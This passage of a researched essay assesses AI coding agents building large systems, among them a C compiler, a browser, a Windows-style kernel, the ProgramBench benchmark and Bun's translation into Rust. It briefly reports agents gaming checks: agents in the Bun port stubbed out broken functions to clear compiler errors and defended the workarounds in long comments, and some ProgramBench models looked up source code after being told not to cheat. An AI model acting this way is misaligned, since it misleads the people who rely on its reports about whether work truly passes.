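The engine's one strength was that it could translate a pattern into machine code, which speeds up long searches. Luu typed a few sentences, and an agent built the feature into his own version of ripgrep. The ordinary matcher starts the search while another thread compiles the pattern, and the search switches to the compiled version when it is ready. He tested it on searches that Codex had run on his machine. In *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore* he reports that a few very simple ones ran two to four times as fast. On representative searches of the kind he was trying to improve, the gain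 was about 7 per cent, or roughly four seconds off a one-minute search. Short searches generally become slower, which he accepts because the long ones bother him more.

A modified version of Rust's build tools helped more, making builds from scratch much faster and repeat builds moderately faster, even though Luu avoided making his own version of the compiler's front end.

He estimates that these projects would once have taken him a year or more, but took only a low single-digit number of hours of his time. If a year is 2,000 working hours and he spent four, his time fell by a factor of 500. This figure excludes the agent's time, which was a month for the regex engine alone.

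Luu made the best design decisions in this case. He knew from his work on Bing that people who search the same files repeatedly are better off with an index, which records where each word occurs so that the program need not read every file. He made the faster scanner anyway, for fun. He also cut much of the operating-system overhead by moving from a Mac to Linux, which required no new code. An agent told to speed up ripgrep will probably produce a faster ripgrep, but a 7 per cent gain is small compared with what the right index could achieve.

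Bolder designs also become practical when code takes less work to write. In a comment that Luu quotes, Malis argues that writing the code was the hard part for some kinds of software, contrary to what programmers often say. A just-in-time compiler, which translates a program into machine code while it runs, would speed up many programs, yet few have one. Malis infers that it was usually too hard to write. Bing's index had several specialised compilers because one very senior engineer had the skill, the inclination and the freedom to write them. Luu thinks it plausible that within some years people will tailor even databases to a single workload. Such a database would not get the wide use that Dix relies on to expose faults.

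Luu describes his tools as "works for me" quality. Turning one into a useful product or open-source project would take a lot more work, and he expects AI to speed up that work by a smaller factor. He can use a regex engine only for the long searches where it is faster and ignore the patterns on which it is slow. A public library has to accept any pattern, including one an attacker chose because it takes hours to match.

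He also denies that software is "solved". Each new model can complete more in one attempt, so he gives it harder projects and ends up further from the point where everything just works. He says this is because models' ability to build things has grown faster than their ability to check what they build without close guidance. If that is generally true, it weakens Dix's forecast, which depends on checking keeping up with building.

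Willison (2026) makes nearly the same distinction on *Lenny's Podcast*. He thinks typing out the code is the only one of an engineer's responsibilities that is fading. Engineers still have to know what is possible, what is worth building and how to make it fast and secure. He finds it hard to imagine someone without technical knowledge making good software for other people, and not only for themselves.

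However, people may not keep the design work. Luu built a program to play the board game Azul with the models of late 2025, and nearly every suggestion they made was wrong. A couple of times he let a model choose how to run the program on several processor cores, but its reasoning was faulty, so he spent 30 minutes reading about the subject himself. In 2026 Gabriel Cangussu, working with newer models that were much better at such programs, made one that easily beats Luu's, apparently in much less time. This is some evidence that models can take over technical design. The evidence is limited because a game-playing program can be judged by its score, while a new abstraction, as Lattner argued, has no test suite yet.

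### Languages as a reversible choice

The choice of programming language was once among the most lasting design decisions, because a rewrite took too much work. In May, Willison (2026) quoted Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of the infrastructure company HashiCorp, who thinks Bun's developers could now move it to probably any language in a week or two. Hashimoto therefore doubts that the Bun translation is a victory for Rust, which he calls "expendable" because the developers could discard it just as easily.

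Ronacher (2026), in *Fast and Hard Code*, agrees that the choice of language matters much less than it did. Programmers can ship software in a language they have never learned, so more of them pick languages with a reputation for speed, partly because of marketing. He cites a Cloudflare service with a Git engine written entirely in Zig, which compiles to about 100 kilobytes. He also sees people taking on systems work that many developers would previously have left to specialists, such as custom network drivers, cryptography and eBPF, a way of running small programs inside the Linux kernel. Ronacher does not know how far programming is "solved", but he thinks there may be more developers who want software to be fast and small, as well as more slop.

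If a project can replace its language, it can replace its code, and it has to keep only its tests, its data formats and the reasons behind its design. But Hashimoto's point holds only where there is a good oracle. Without one, nobody can tell whether a translation has preserved a program's behaviour, so the old language remains a form of lock-in. Easy translation makes a poor choice of language less harmful, but the choice still matters because languages differ in how much they check. Rust's compiler rejects many memory errors that a C compiler lets through, so it gives an agent a quick oracle on every build.

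### Whether someone has to understand the code

Alex Ewerlöf writes about reliability engineering, builds products with language models and has made his own harness. In *Coding is NOT solved*, Ewerlöf (2026) nevertheless argues that people cannot hand their understanding over to AI. He regards code as a by-product of working out what a system should do. In his view, someone who hands that process over gets the code without the understanding, and so cannot take responsibility for the system or repair it when the AI fails. He adds that most of the cost of software at scale comes after it is built, in maintenance, reliability and security.

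Ewerlöf accepts that nobody strictly needs to read the code of personal software, proofs of concept, or throwaway automation whose results a person can check. He also lists AI used as a weapon, where harm is the purpose. For everything else, the time people spend understanding the code should depend on how much risk they can bear. They can bear less when the software has many users or when one failure sets off others, and more when they can contain a failure or notice it early.

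By this classification, Luu's tools are personal software and Dix's two features are proofs of concept. Their first-hand evidence therefore comes from cases Ewerlöf already exempts from the objection. A kernel or a widely used compiler is at the opposite extreme. Among Dix's examples, only Bun is a serious test of the objection.

Ewerlöf's argument is much weaker than his others when he expects coding to be among the last things the current generation of language models takes over, because computers do not tolerate errors of logic. That strictness gives agents feedback to learn from, and, as he himself describes, they use error messages to repair their code.

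One reply to his main objection is that engineers never fully understood large systems by reading them. The Linux kernel has about 40 million lines. Someone who read 300 lines an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need 67 years to finish, and most of the code would have changed by then. Kernel developers instead learn how the parts fit together, run experiments, study logs, and ask whoever knows the part that is misbehaving. They could do nearly all of this with code that agents wrote, and could ask an agent their questions.

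The reply is right about any one engineer but less convincing about the whole group. For most parts of the kernel, somebody has read the changes and can explain the reasons for them, but agents can produce a system with parts that no person has understood. An agent can explain such a part by reading the code, but it cannot recover the reason for a decision unless an earlier agent wrote it down.

Addy Osmani takes a position between the two. Two years ago he advised programmers to review every line that AI generated. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) now considers careful human reading only one way to review a change, and not always the best. In his view, agents can do most of the reviewing for some changes and share it with people for sensitive ones, but a person must still answer for each decision to ship. Ewerlöf's objection applies here, because that person may not understand what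 they are answering for. The disagreement should become visible when a system breaks. Engineers who have never read an agent-written database understand it well enough if they can restore it as quickly as one that their colleagues wrote.

### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about what to call programming, and some is about how much risk people should accept. The rest depends on questions that evidence can answer:

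1. How good is the systems software that agents build from an empty repository? Dix needs it to approach the quality of established systems, while Lattner expects conventional designs that work poorly outside their tests.
2. Do systems that agents have translated hold up when many people depend on them? Dix bases much of his case on Bun. Eini expects rewrites to lose years of accumulated fixes.
3. How far does quality extend beyond the checks, and can agents write the missing checks themselves? Dix's forecast requires checks that keep pace with the code, and Luu sees them falling behind.
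4. Can agents repair, speed up and maintain large systems for years, including code that no person has read? Cherny reports that they have begun to do so at Anthropic. Ewerlöf thinks that people who do not understand a system cannot look after it.
5. Have agents produced new algorithms or abstractions, or do people still supply them? If agents can invent good designs, Lattner is wrong about their limits, and the work that Willison expects engineers to keep is less secure.
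6. Do companies need fewer programmers, or do they attempt more with the ones they have? Cheap code could have either effect, and Malis's call for ambition assumes that there is much more software worth building.

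## Systems that agents built from an empty repository

Nicholas Carlini asked each model in Anthropic's Claude 4 series to write a C compiler that could build Linux. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. Opus 4.6 got much further in February 2026. Anthropic published the code, and outsiders were running the compiler within days.

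### How sixteen agents wrote a C compiler

Carlini asked for an optimising compiler, written in Rust, that relied on no other compiler, could be used in place of GCC and could compile code for several kinds of processor. Sixteen agents worked on it for two weeks without internet access. They ran in the simple loop of restarts and task files. No agent was in charge, and each usually picked what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem.

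Working in parallel went well while there were hundreds of separate tests, since each agent could take a different failing one. Once about 99 per cent of the tests passed, each agent tried to get a different small project, such as SQLite or Lua, to compile. The Linux kernel came next and was effectively one enormous test, so all sixteen agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes.

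Carlini got the agents working in parallel again by using GCC as an oracle. A new test harness compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the files the agents' compiler had handled. If it failed, the harness could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again. If exactly one of the 2,844 C files in one ordinary kernel configuration is miscompiled, halving the suspects each time finds it in at most twelve builds. Agents that start from different random selections tend to find different bugs. But some files failed only in combination with another file. A random half of the kernel contains both members of such a pair only about one time in four, so Carlini had to add a separate search for pairs.

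Most of Carlini's own effort went into tests and feedback. Test output had to be short, because long output fills the context window. Left alone, the agents would also spend hours running tests, so Carlini gave them a quick option that ran only 1 or 10 per cent of the tests, with a different sample for each agent. Sixteen independent samples of 10 per cent would together cover about 81 per cent of the tests (1 − 0.9¹⁶), so some regressions could get past every agent. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini added stricter automatic checks on each change.

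Over nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents used 2 billion input tokens and generated 140 million output tokens, which cost just under $20,000. The compiler has about 100,000 lines, so the agents generated 1,400 tokens for each line of the finished compiler. A line of code takes perhaps ten or twenty tokens, so nearly all the output must have gone into reasoning, tool calls and code that agents later replaced. The $20,000 excludes Carlini's time and the decades of work that other people had already put into GCC and its tests.

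### What the compiler can do

The compiler passes 99 per cent of the tests in most of the suites Carlini tried, including the GCC torture tests, a collection of awkward programs that GCC's developers use to expose errors. It can build the game Doom and a version of Linux that boots on three families of processor. The repository page, Anthropic's *Claude's C Compiler*, reports that PostgreSQL, a large database, passes all 237 of its regression tests when built with the agents' compiler, and that fifteen other projects also pass their own tests.

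*Evaluating Claude’s C Compiler Against GCC* (shbhmrzd, 2026) repeats the common criticism that the compiler relied on GCC's assembler, which turns the compiler's text output into machine code, and GCC's linker, which joins the pieces into one program. According to Carlini's post, the agents had started on their own assembler and linker last, both were still buggy, and the demonstration video used GCC's. The repository page lists the agents' versions as the default on all four supported processor types, with GCC's as an optional fallback, and reports that the sixteen projects above pass without GCC's tools. The criticism therefore applies to the demonstration but not to the published compiler.

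The agents' compiler still relies on GCC for one part of Linux, the code that an x86 computer runs in an old 16-bit mode when it begins to boot. Linux limits this code to 32 kilobytes, but the agents' compiler produced more than 60.

The agents' own tools also failed an early test. harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026) reports that on 8 February the agents' compiler compiled all 2,844 kernel files without an error, but the build then failed at the linking stage with about 40,000 undefined references. The article attributes these to malformed entries in the compiled files. An assembler writes those entries. This test apparently used the agents' assembler, while Carlini's demonstration used GCC's, which may be why Carlini's kernel booted and this one never linked.

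Ordinary use exposed simpler faults. The "hello world" example on the repository page did not compile on fresh installations of two common Linux systems, because the compiler looked for two standard header files in the wrong place. The page itself lists a more dangerous limitation. C programmers mark a variable as atomic when several threads will change it at once, but the compiler accepts the mark and ignores it. Two threads that each add one to a shared counter could then both read 7 and both write 8. The program would lose a count without any error message, and a test that uses one thread would never catch the fault.

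### Why its programs are slow

Even with all its optimisations on, the compiler produces less efficient code than GCC with optimisation off, as Carlini acknowledges. The site harshanu.space compiled SQLite with both and ran 42 database operations. The unoptimised GCC build took 10.3 seconds. The build from Claude's compiler gave the same results but took 2 hours and 6 minutes, 737 times as long.

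That figure is widely repeated but misleading, because a single query took 7,432 seconds, or about 98 per cent of the total. Without that query, the Claude version needed roughly nine times as much processor time as the GCC version. This is much closer to the result for the site's small test program with many variables, which ran 4.2 times as slowly. The main cause is that the compiled code makes little use of registers, the few very fast storage places inside a processor, and copies nearly every value out to memory and back through just one of them. shbhmrzd found the same copying in a function that only adds two numbers.

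The slow query, which finds the rows of one table that have no match in another, took 158,000 times as long with the agents' compiler as with GCC. The GCC build of SQLite must have used a shortcut that the other build did not. harshanu.space instead attributes the slowdown to a loop of about a billion steps, each several times slower than it should be, but that would make the whole loop only several times slower. The GCC build also finished in 0.047 seconds, so it cannot have run that loop, which would have required more than 20 billion steps a second. Most likely, the agents' compiler mistranslated some part of SQLite in a way that changed its choice of method but not its answers. The agents tested nearly everything by comparing answers, which would not reveal such a bug.

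### FastRender

Cursor chose a browser for its experiment because browsers are large and have detailed specifications, and people can see whether they work. The project, FastRender, ran on a much larger scale than the compiler. Lin reports that the agents produced over a million lines of code in close to a week. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), which draws on an interview, reports that about 2,000 agents were active at the peak and made thousands of commits (recorded changes) per hour. People could stop a run once it had started, but they could not steer it.

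The repository contained copies of the official standards for HTML, CSS and JavaScript, and comments in the code cite them. The agents also compared screenshots of their pages with reference images. They made some large decisions alone. One turned off JavaScript because the engine was unfinished. Another added QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, to avoid waiting for the agents that were writing a new one.

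The announcement drew over 6 million views, according to Fortune (2026), and some readers tried to build the browser. On 16 January, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported 34 compile errors and could not find a commit among the latest 100 that compiled cleanly. In a forum thread that lumpa started, Willison replied that the agents had been compiling the code all along and that only the public automatic builds were failing.

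Lin's interview partly reconciles the two. The harness was designed to let agents commit small errors, because requiring every commit to compile would have made thousands of agents wait for one another. Lin says that other agents soon fixed these errors and that the number of errors stayed stable. At 2,000 commits an hour, 100 commits cover three minutes, so this policy would produce a run of broken ones. But the broken commits also mean that Cursor published the code without first picking a working version. According to the forum user embedding-shape, someone who did get the code to compile had to spend two hours fixing errors and bugs.

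Cursor soon added build instructions for Lin's browser. Willison followed them on 19 January and got a working window. Google's home page was legible, but its buttons were badly styled and a huge plus sign floated near one of them. Willison's own site looked mostly right. The interview, four days later, describes Wikipedia and CNN as usable but a little slow.

It is doubtful how much of this the agents wrote from scratch. Cursor's chief executive had listed HTML parsing and a custom JavaScript engine among the parts written from scratch. But the forum user nindalf found that the project depended on html5ever and cssparser, two libraries from Servo, an open-source browser engine that began at Mozilla. The agents had also copied in and altered Taffy, a library that handles two of the main ways of laying out a page. The blogger Stefan Todoran, quoted by the consultancy Software Improvement Group,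 found from the agents' planning documents that they had used Servo and Chromium as guides. Lin's explanation is that nobody had told the agents which parts to write themselves.

The most serious criticism came from Gregory Terzian, a developer of the Servo browser engine who posts as polyglotfacto. He read the part that decides when to redraw the page and wrote that its design "makes zero sense". A browser works through a queue of tasks, and after each one it must run any follow-up jobs the page has queued. Under the HTML standard, redrawing is also a task, so the follow-up jobs must run after it too. In their notes, the agents instead schedule a page's animation code separately from normal tasks, and cite the standard as the reason. A page that relies on the standard's order could then run its steps in the wrong order.

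The agents misread the standard even though it was in their repository. Their checks could not have revealed the error, because a screenshot of a page with JavaScript off looks the same whichever order the browser uses.

Code size is also a poor measure of what the agents achieved. Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla engineer, told The Register in *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale* that Servo and Ladybird, another independent browser, do much more than FastRender with about a million lines each. Annoyed by the publicity, embedding-shapes spent three days directing a single Codex agent to build a basic browser in 20,000 lines, without external Rust libraries. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, found that it displayed his site well apart from a missing image. FastRender was by then about 80 times as long. It attempted more, and nobody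 has compared the two feature by feature, but a skilled person with one agent had produced much of the same visible result.

### A Windows-style kernel

Matt Suiche had Claude Fable 5 write a kernel in the style of NT, the kernel inside Windows. Suiche works on autonomous security agents at the company Tolmo, so he has a stake in what agents can do. An AI agent also narrates the posts about the kernel on his site, but they include detailed times and counts and a frank account of what is missing.

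*Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* (Suiche, 2026) describes a kernel that the model wrote from the prompt "Write a compatible ntoskrnl in rust. Modern, well documented/commented." (Ntoskrnl is the file that holds the Windows kernel.) The model listed the parts of NT in order of dependency and wrote them from the bottom up. After 38 minutes of active work, it had written about 5,100 lines, which started in an emulator and passed 14 self-tests. They included a scheduler, memory management, interrupt handling, and the parts that keep track of objects and pass requests to devices. The kernel could not load or run any program, and its threads existed only for its self-tests.

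Suiche, in *Fable 5's 38-Minute Kernel, Part II*, stresses that the model found two hard bugs before it first started the kernel. One was in the kernel itself, which has to tell the interrupt controller that it has finished with an interrupt before it switches to another thread, or the controller can lock up. The other was in the simulated hardware the model had written for its tests, where several threads shared a value when each should have had its own. Suiche concedes that the model also wrote the self-tests, and that nobody had systematically searched the kernel for timing errors, the most likely serious faults in a scheduler.

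Fable 5 generated about 407,000 tokens for those 5,100 lines, or 80 per line, compared with 1,400 per line for the C compiler. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that a plausible first version takes relatively few tokens and that most of the work comes afterwards. The kernel's later history is consistent with this. Over the next eight days, an older model, Opus 4.8, took 7,491 turns, compared with Fable 5's 197, and added about 7,400 lines in new files and made around 1,290 edits.

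By 22 June this work had enabled the kernel to load unmodified Windows drivers and run three small Microsoft programs, sort.exe, choice.exe and where.exe. At that point the Windows command prompt, cmd.exe, started and exited but could not carry out arbitrary commands; by 3 July it could. *A Windows Kernel in a Browser Tab* (Suiche, 2026) describes the kernel running in a web page, where visitors can type commands into Microsoft's own cmd.exe and run sort.exe, where.exe, whoami.exe and more.com.

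These programs need Windows's system libraries, and the kernel provides substitutes. When a program needs a function that the substitutes lack, the kernel supplies an empty one that returns zero and records its name. The agent uses the recorded names to decide what to write next. This is an efficient way to get a particular program running, but the substitutes cover only what those programs need, much as the C compiler's system headers did. A program that calls an empty function may also keep running with a wrong result.

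Typing "dir | sort" should send a list of files through a pipe, a channel between two programs, and print it in order. This common feature still failed in July, partly because of a design decision. Programs refer to files and pipes by number. Windows keeps a separate list of numbers for each program, but this kernel kept one list for the whole system, so a newly started program could get the number that its parent had just given to a pipe. A single list is simpler and does no harm while only one program runs, but by the time it caused problems, a good deal of other code depended on it.

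### ProgramBench

Each of these projects is a single case that its makers chose to publicise. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure the same ability across 200 programs, from small command-line tools to SQLite, the PHP language and the video converter FFmpeg.

The agent receives a finished program and its user documentation, but not its source code. It can run the program freely, but file permissions prevent it from reading the machine code. It must then write a program that behaves the same way, using any language and internal design. It has six hours and 1,000 steps to do this, without internet access.

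The agent is scored on tests it never sees. Another agent created them by running the original program on a wide range of inputs and recording the results, adding tests until they covered as much of the code as it could manage. The team threw out any test that the original program failed or that a dummy program passed. About 249,000 tests remained, with a median of 770 per program. They still miss a good deal of code, including more than a third of PHP's, but these gaps can only make it easier to pass.

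A program counts as resolved if it passes every test. None of the nine models resolved any of the 200 programs. The best model, Opus 4.7, passed at least 95 per cent of the tests on six programs (3 per cent). Opus 4.6 reached that level on five programs and Sonnet 4.6 on about three, while the other six models did not reach it on any. All nine models did better on small tools and poorly on FFmpeg and PHP.

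The headline figure of zero is less bad than it sounds, because a program must pass every test to count as resolved. A program with a 99 per cent chance of passing each test, independently of the others, would pass all 770 about once in 2,300 attempts. Real failures cluster, so the odds would be somewhat better, but the Claude C compiler, which passed 99 per cent of the torture tests, would also count as unresolved.

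The attempts were also cheap. Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 per program, about a five-thousandth of the compiler's budget, and GPT 5.4 stopped after 16 calls when it could have made hundreds. A harness that kept restarting the agents might well do better, although Sonnet 4.6 spent seven times as much as Opus 4.7 and did worse. The scores are for the models of spring 2026, and Fable 5 came out a month after the paper.

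Yang and colleagues also tested whether models were reciting code they had seen in training, by repeating the test with the original program's language forbidden. Both Opus models did clearly worse, all three GPT models did slightly better, and the rest hardly changed. If recitation explained most of the success, every score should have fallen. But this test would not detect a model that remembered a design and wrote it out in another language, as Lattner suspects happened with the C compiler.

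When the team gave four models internet access and told them not to cheat, a panel of AI judges flagged 20 to 36 per cent of attempts by three of the models, mostly for looking up the source code. The judges often disagreed, so the true rate is uncertain. Even so, the flagged attempts are a reason to trust claims of building from scratch more when the agents were offline, as Carlini's were.

The paper also reports that the agents put their code in a few large files, with longer functions than the originals. *New benchmark out*, a summary on a community site, gives a median of 1,173 lines for the agents' programs and 3,068 for the human versions. Shorter code isn't necessarily worse, but the agents seem not to have written for a future maintainer, which nobody had asked them to do.

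### What the agents had to start from

In every case, people had supplied most of what a builder needs before the first line of code.

| System | Specification | Reference implementation | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | The C language and GCC's additions to it | GCC, which the agents' harness could run | GCC's torture tests, other suites, the tests of existing projects |
| FastRender | Web standards, copied into the repository | Servo and Chromium as guides, with some Servo code | Reference screenshots |
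| NT-style kernel | Windows's interfaces | The layout of Microsoft's kernel | The model's own at first, later Microsoft's programs and drivers |
| ProgramBench | User documentation | The finished program, to run but not to read | Hidden from the agent |

A human programmer writing a C compiler can also use the C standard, GCC and GCC's tests, but would still need far more than two weeks. Much paid systems work also starts from an existing specification, such as adding support for a new processor or a published file format. For such work, the compiler and the kernel are strong evidence that agents can now produce large programs that run.

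They also support Lattner's concession that agents can keep a large program coherent. One compiler design served four types of processor, and Shape of Code counted 32 source directories, each with a document explaining its code. But that coherence had a limit, because when Carlini tried hard to fix the compiler's remaining faults with the same model, new features and repairs kept breaking what already worked. FastRender shows that adding agents does not by itself raise that limit. Its 2,000 agents produced far more code, but they left an unfinished JavaScript engine beside a borrowed one and wrote a redrawing scheme that an expert rejected.

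The familiar boundaries between a compiler's parts also made coordination easier, since sixteen agents with no leader could each take the next obvious problem. Suiche could ask for a kernel in nine words because one of them, "ntoskrnl", named the Windows kernel. For a kind of system that nobody had built, the agents would first have had to agree on its parts, and they might have divided it badly. The kernel's single list of numbers is a small example of a bad decision that agents made even with Windows to copy, and it caused trouble only later.

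ProgramBench could reduce the help that agents get from memory by using programs that a company has never published. Its method needs only a working program, but all 200 of its current programs come from public GitHub repositories, and nearly all the models will have seen at least some of that code in training. Using unpublished programs would measure how well agents can work out a design from behaviour alone, but not whether they can decide what a new system should do, because the company's programmers would already have decided that.

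## Production systems translated into another language

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a browser, and it also installs, tests and packages them. It had more than 22 million downloads a month when agents translated it from Zig into Rust in May 2026. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, has worked at Anthropic since the company bought Bun in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the translation in detail, including much of what went wrong.

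### Why Bun needed another language

In Bun, a garbage collector frees JavaScript values once nothing refers to them, but the Zig code had to free its own memory explicitly. Many of Bun's bugs arose where the two schemes interacted. For example, a JavaScript program could reset a compression stream while a background thread was still writing to it, and the thread would go on using memory that Bun had already freed, an error called a use-after-free. Other bugs freed the same memory twice or never freed it. One function leaked about 6.5 kilobytes on every call.

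In Zig, programmers have to write the cleanup instruction at every place that needs one. Rust lets them attach the cleanup to a type of data, and the compiler inserts it wherever a value of that type goes out of use. The compiler also rejects ordinary Rust code that uses a value after freeing it. Sumner's team had already run a memory-error detector on every change and tested Bun's functions with random input around the clock, but both methods find a bug only after somebody has written it. Sumner doesn't blame Zig, since few programs mix the two kinds of memory as heavily as Bun does.

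He chose a mechanical translation that kept Bun's architecture and left most improvements for later. Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged against either version.

### Eleven days in May

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a porting guide. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* (Gergely Orosz, 2026) describes the guide as a 600-line file. One of its rules bans Rust's standard modules for files and networking, because Bun has its own.

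The Rust compiler also checks how long each piece of data stays valid, which Zig leaves to the programmer. Agents traced where the program used each field of every data structure and proposed a lifetime for it. Two more agents reviewed each difficult case, and the results went into a table for later agents to consult. Sumner read the guide and the table himself.

He tried the method on three of the 1,448 Zig files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust, two reviewed it for mistakes, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers worked in separate context windows, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to find out why the code was wrong.

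One bug they caught later shows how translating code into Rust can add a memory error. To close a pipe, Bun passes it to libuv, a C library, which closes it a moment later and keeps the pipe's address until then. But the translated code let Rust free the pipe automatically as soon as it had made the request, so libuv would have used freed memory and then freed it again. The code compiled because the Rust compiler cannot check what a C library will do with an address.

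The full run went wrong within about two minutes of Sumner starting it, because the agents shared one folder. One agent ran a Git command that sets aside all uncommitted work, another ran the command that brings it back, and then one ran a command that discards it. Giving every agent its own copy of the repository would have filled the disk, so Sumner divided them among four copies and banned those Git commands, along with compiling and anything else slow. About 64 agents worked at once, 16 on each copy. At their fastest they wrote 1,300 lines a minute, though none of the code worked yet.

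The next job was to make the translated code compile. Sumner wanted to split Bun into about 100 crates, the units that Rust compiles separately, but crates cannot depend on one another in a circle. Removing the circles exposed about 16,000 compiler errors. Some agents removed errors by replacing the broken functions with empty ones, and wrote long comments to defend their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

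Once Bun could start, agents ran its tests in batches and repaired the failures, first on one machine and then on the project's test servers. In the first run on the servers, 972 of roughly 4,200 test files failed, even though two reviewers had by then examined every line of the code. Two days later, 23 were still failing. On 14 May every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Sumner checked that the tests were actually running, tried a number of commands by hand and merged the code. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test to achieve this result.

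### What it cost, and compared with what

The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and the change that Sumner merged added 1,009,272 lines. The tests make about 1.39 million individual checks (assertions) on Linux. The agents' tokens would have cost an outside customer about $165,000, or 16 cents per added line, compared with 20 cents per line for Carlini's C compiler.

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do the same work by hand. Orosz compares the token bill to one engineer's annual base salary at a mid-tier American company. If both are right, the tokens cost a third of what the three engineers' salaries would have, and the work took a thirty-third of the time.

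The saving in money leaves out Sumner's own pay and the years of work behind the tests. The saving in time depends on which date counts as the end of the project. The announcement *Bun 1.4* is dated 20 August 2026, so the first stable version in Rust came out 109 days, or a bit less than a third of a year, after the translation began. A version written by hand would also have needed time to stabilize after the merge, and Bun's developers added many unrelated features over the summer, so the translation was probably between three and thirty times as fast as a rewrite by hand.

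The agents also did not take work from three engineers. Sumner writes that without agents, his team would have kept repairing memory bugs one at a time, and would never have given up a year of fixes and features for a rewrite.

*Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outside analysis of the project's history, sorts the commits by time zone and attributes 6,667 to agents and 88 to Sumner. These counts give some idea of who typed the code but little of who made the decisions, because Sumner spent most of the eleven days reading the agents' output and rewriting their instructions.

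### Identical code that behaved differently

By July, Bun's developers knew of 19 regressions from the translation and had fixed them all. Sumner traces most of them to code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but means something different.

The clearest example involves assertions, which are statements that stop a program if something that should be true is false. In simplified form, the original and the translation looked like this:

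```
// Zig
assert(graph.insert(file) == expected);

// Rust
debug_assert!(graph.insert(file) == expected);
```

Each line appears to insert a file into a graph and check that it landed in the expected position. In Zig, assert is an ordinary function, so the program evaluates its argument before calling it. The program therefore inserts the file in every build, even if the position is never checked.

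Rust's debug_assert! is a macro, which the compiler expands before it generates the program. In a debug build, which developers use while testing, it expands into the insertion and the check. In a release build, which users receive, the compiler removes the whole expression, including the insertion, so that the check takes no time.

The graph belonged to the part of Bun that updates a web page while its author edits the code. In release builds, it lacked an entry that React, a popular library for building web pages, relied on. Some pages then failed with an error about a missing property, far from the line that had caused it. Debug builds worked, so a developer could not have reproduced the fault in one. The fix is to insert the file first and put only the resulting position inside the assertion. Once someone knows about this kind of bug, an agent or a simple search can look for every other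 assertion that changes data.

Two other regressions had different causes. One agent had left a placeholder of 64 where the original used 2,048, with a comment saying that a later phase would supply the real value, but none did. This lowered the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects exceeded the new limit. Reaching the limit also exposed an off-by-one error that the agents had copied from the Zig code. The old release builds for macOS and Linux had no bounds checks, so they would have written past the end of the list. The Rust version crashed instead, which was a new problem for users but safer than silently corrupting memory.

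Sumner also counts 128 bugs that occur in the last Zig version but not in version 1.4. One leaked about 3 megabytes of memory each time a program used Bun to package a project. After 2,000 builds, the Zig version used 6,745 megabytes of memory and the Rust version used 609. The developers had tried to fix this leak in Zig, but without automatic cleanup they never felt sure enough of the change to merge it. They also improved their leak detector and searched for leaks, so automatic cleanup alone does not account for all 128 fixes.

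### Bun in use

Claude Code has run on the Rust version of Bun since 17 June. Sumner reports that Claude Code started 10 per cent faster on Linux and that hardly anybody noticed the change. Willison (2026) checked the copy of Claude Code on his own machine for the Rust version and found a preview version of Bun 1.4 and the names of 563 Rust source files.

The best outside test comes from Prisma, which hosts customers' programs on Bun. Its engineers had been trying to fix a memory leak that appeared when a program repeatedly read the same stored file. The last Zig version passed 900 megabytes after about 96 reads and eventually ran out of memory. A Rust build did 4,096 reads and never used more than about 118 megabytes. Prisma also found that when a sleeping program woke up, Bun kept treating dead database connections as live, so new queries waited forever. The Rust build recovered in Prisma's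 tests. Prisma launched its service on that build, but claims only that it fixed the failures its engineers could reproduce. The two builds also differed in other ways, so the change of language may not explain all of the improvement.

The official release makes it even harder to isolate the effect of the translation. Bun's notes for version 1.4 report more than 2,900 fixed issues and up to 35 per cent less memory use, but the notes cover all changes since version 1.3.0. These include a change of memory allocator that is unrelated to Rust.

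Version 1.4.1 followed about two weeks later and fixed at least 15 faults that Bun's release notes label as regressions in 1.4.0. For example, network requests with a time limit of four seconds or less timed out early, and a common way of deleting a folder and its contents raised an error. The notes do not give the causes of these faults. One of them, a stack overflow when joining the items of an array that contains itself, almost certainly came from Apple's JavaScript engine, which the agents never translated. The translation's known regressions therefore number between 19, if it caused none of the others, and 33, if it caused them all. Even 33 is small for a program of this size, although more may surface.

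The move to Rust has not ended Bun's memory errors. Version 1.4.1 fixed one on Windows, where closing the standard input at the wrong moment could corrupt memory. According to Bun's notes, version 1.4.2 fixed a bug that made Bun close a file twice, which could close an unrelated file. Either bug may predate the translation, but both resemble the ones that prompted it.

Rust can't rule out such errors in code that programmers mark as unsafe, which permits operations the compiler cannot check. In July, Bun had about 13,000 unsafe markers, covering roughly 27,000 of its 780,000 lines. Most of the marked blocks are one line long and deal with an address or a call from a C or C++ library. A mistake in one of them can damage memory that safe code relies on. A commenter in a forum thread, *Bun's Rust rewrite has been merged*, objects to comparing this count with that of Deno, a rival runtime, because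 Deno keeps its connections to its JavaScript engine in a separate repository. The old Bun is a more useful comparison, because any of its lines could perform such unchecked operations and programmers couldn't search for the dangerous ones.

Agents and people have been reviewing and fixing this code since the merge. *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), a summary of one week's changes in May, counts 36 repaired security issues that attackers might have been able to reach. Sumner reports that the code had gone through eleven rounds of security review by July, and that 100 billion runs of Bun's parsers on generated input led to about 15 proposed fixes.

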